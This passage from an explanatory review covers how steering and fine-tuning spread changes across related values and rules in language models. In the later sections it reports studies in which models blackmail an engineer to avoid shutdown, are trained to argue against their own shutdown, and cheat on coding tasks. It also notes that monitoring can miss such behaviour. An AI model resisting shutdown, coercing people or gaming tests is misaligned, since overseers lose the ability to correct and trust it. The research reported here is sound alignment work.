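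When both behaviours in a pair significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Making Gemma-3-4B more thorough also made it disclose more uncertainty, but making it disclose more uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between vectors is symmetric, so it cannot explain opposite signs. It accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

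Entailment can't explain the opposite signs either. If thoroughness entailed disclosing uncertainty, more disclosure could be evidence for thoroughness but never against it. Some side effects may instead depend on how later layers process the steering vector. Ong and colleagues modelled this process using only text from the unsteered model and correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects they flagged as major.

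The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) also found that side effects depend on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Suppressing refusals consistently made sycophancy worse, but steering against hallucination shifted political views in opposite directions in different models. If hallucination and political views were linked in meaning, the shift would probably have the same direction in every model.

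### Human values on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values on a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to go together, while opposite values, such as power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to conflict. These relations are a mix of associations and means-end links rather than logical ones. Someone can want both power and everyone's welfare without contradiction, but pursuing one may get in the way of the other.

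Models partly reproduce this pattern. In *Value Portrait* (2025), steering GPT-4o towards power lowered its score for universalism by 1.10 and raised its score for achievement by 0.49. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) extracted a direction for each of ten values. Two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variation among these directions, and within them the values formed clusters that matched Schwartz's broader groups.

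Whether related values move when one is steered depends on how researchers find the steering vector. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) placed 20 values around the circle, 18° apart, and used the cosine of the angle between two values as their expected similarity. The cosine is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. They then compared seven steering methods on Qwen3.5-9B.

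| How the method finds its vector | Correlation with the circle, original model | Correlation with the circle, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| From differences between activations (four methods) | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.20 to 0.33 |
| By optimising for the desired answers (three methods) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Both kinds of method changed the target value about equally well, so testing that value alone would not have distinguished them. But methods that used differences between activations tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones, while the others shifted related values less predictably.

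A model's values can also depend on one another in ways that Schwartz's theory does not predict. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B a questionnaire on 17 values. The models answered it in 100 roles and while the researchers strengthened one of 25 sparse autoencoder latents. The researchers then inferred a causal graph of each model's values from the answers, and had GPT-4o draw a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory.

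They tested the graphs on new roles and questions. When they steered Llama with latents, values changed 74% of the time when its own graph predicted a change and 46% of the time when it did not. The reference graph's figures were 49% and 55%, so it did not identify the values that were more likely to change. Gemma's own graph was only slightly informative, at 57% and 51%.

A causal graph resembles separate variables joined by rules, but Kang and colleagues inferred theirs from answers and did not locate it inside the networks. Agreement with Schwartz's circle also would not show that a model reasons from one value to another, because the model could learn the same pattern by association from text about people who hold these values together.

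### From a principle to its cases

A more direct test of entailment is to teach a model a general rule and check whether it applies the rule to new cases. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) used the rule that every final answer must go in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions to math problems, then asked it about other subjects, such as gifts or technical instructions.

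| Training data | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| Boxed solutions, each with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| Boxed solutions, each with a neutral sentence that does not mention boxes | 62.5% |

The first row shows that examples of a rule in one subject need not teach it for others. The second row looks like entailment, because "always" covers gifts as well as mathematics. Stating the rule worked equally well when training did not reward the boxed answer itself. But the neutral sentence produced much of the effect without entailing anything, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, so only part of the improvement clearly depends on stating the rule.

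The model also learned to write the rule in its answers and could then follow what it had written. This resembles putting a new fact in the prompt. It does not show that training changed a general rule inside the network and that the change then carried over to specific cases.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious version of the problem. Their test scenarios gave Claude Sonnet 4 a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

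Training on advice to users worked even better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as about 85 million tokens of the scenarios, with a misconduct rate of about 1%. When they left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%. So the content of the reasons mattered, and the principles carried over from giving advice to taking action.

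This is the best evidence that teaching a principle can affect cases absent from the training data, but association probably contributed too. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. A general rule against sabotage would apply under any name, so some of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on the Claude character. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not specifically about blackmail and were meant to change what the model expected of AI characters.

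Models generalised less reliably from cases to the principle than from the principle to cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. Good behaviour in some cases does not entail the general rule, so this is not a logical failure.

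### Removing the reason for a rule

If a model follows a rule as a means to a goal, weakening the goal should also weaken the rule. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closest to testing this. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six cheeses that are common there. One version gave no reasons for the rules, another said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other four from the rule to favour America. In the third version, for example, the reason to avoid harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

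The third version could state this link. When the researchers asked it to explain a choice, it cited benefits to America. They then applied *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. They rewarded either harmful answers to requests written as mathematics problems or cheating on coding tasks.

The preference for America often weakened during this training. If the other rules had depended on it, they should have weakened more in the version that derived them from it. But harmful answers were about equally common across versions, as were arguments that the rule against harm did not apply. No version consistently kept its preferences better than the others. The preference for American cheeses is the most informative case because gpt-oss-20b did not originally have it. This preference mostly remained, even though one version had learned it as a consequence of favouring America.

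So the model could give a reason for its rules, but there was little sign that the rules depended on that reason. But the evidence is limited. The preference for America weakened as a side effect, and the researchers did not deliberately remove it while keeping everything else the same. The training also taught each rule directly, which may have given the rule support separate from the reason, as in the assignment for the chatbot. Each version went through only one round of character training.

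### Containing a change or letting it spread

The case for keeping attributes separate is that developers rarely want every change that training produces. Someone who trains a model to solve coding problems does not want it to learn to cheat. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for departing from a reference persona during reinforcement learning. The penalty reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. Training only the last layers can also limit the spread of unsafe behaviour, although it did not help with sycophancy.

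Isolation is risky when the developer wants to add a general rule. If the shop's chatbot were taught honesty using questions about prices, with a penalty for changing anything else, it might describe itself as honest and still lie about refunds. Kutasov and colleagues warn of a similar risk, that a model might memorise documents about the constitution without acting on them. Monitoring might not reveal the problem, since a latent for honesty can miss specific cases just as one for Europe can miss French cities.

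Coherent spread is meant to prevent this, but the same methods can spread an unwanted value. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animals and, in a separate experiment, to argue against its own shutdown. In the shutdown experiment, training on the answers that gave the most explicit reasons produced the most self-preservation in 36 new scenarios. Some of those reasons treated avoiding shutdown as a means to another end, such as not losing unfinished work.

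A developer who wants a value to spread only to the cases it entails must first decide what those cases are. This is harder than determining which continent a country belongs to, which can be looked up in an atlas. For example, the developer must decide whether "never deceive" forbids a model from writing a lying character in a story or helping a user plan a surprise party.
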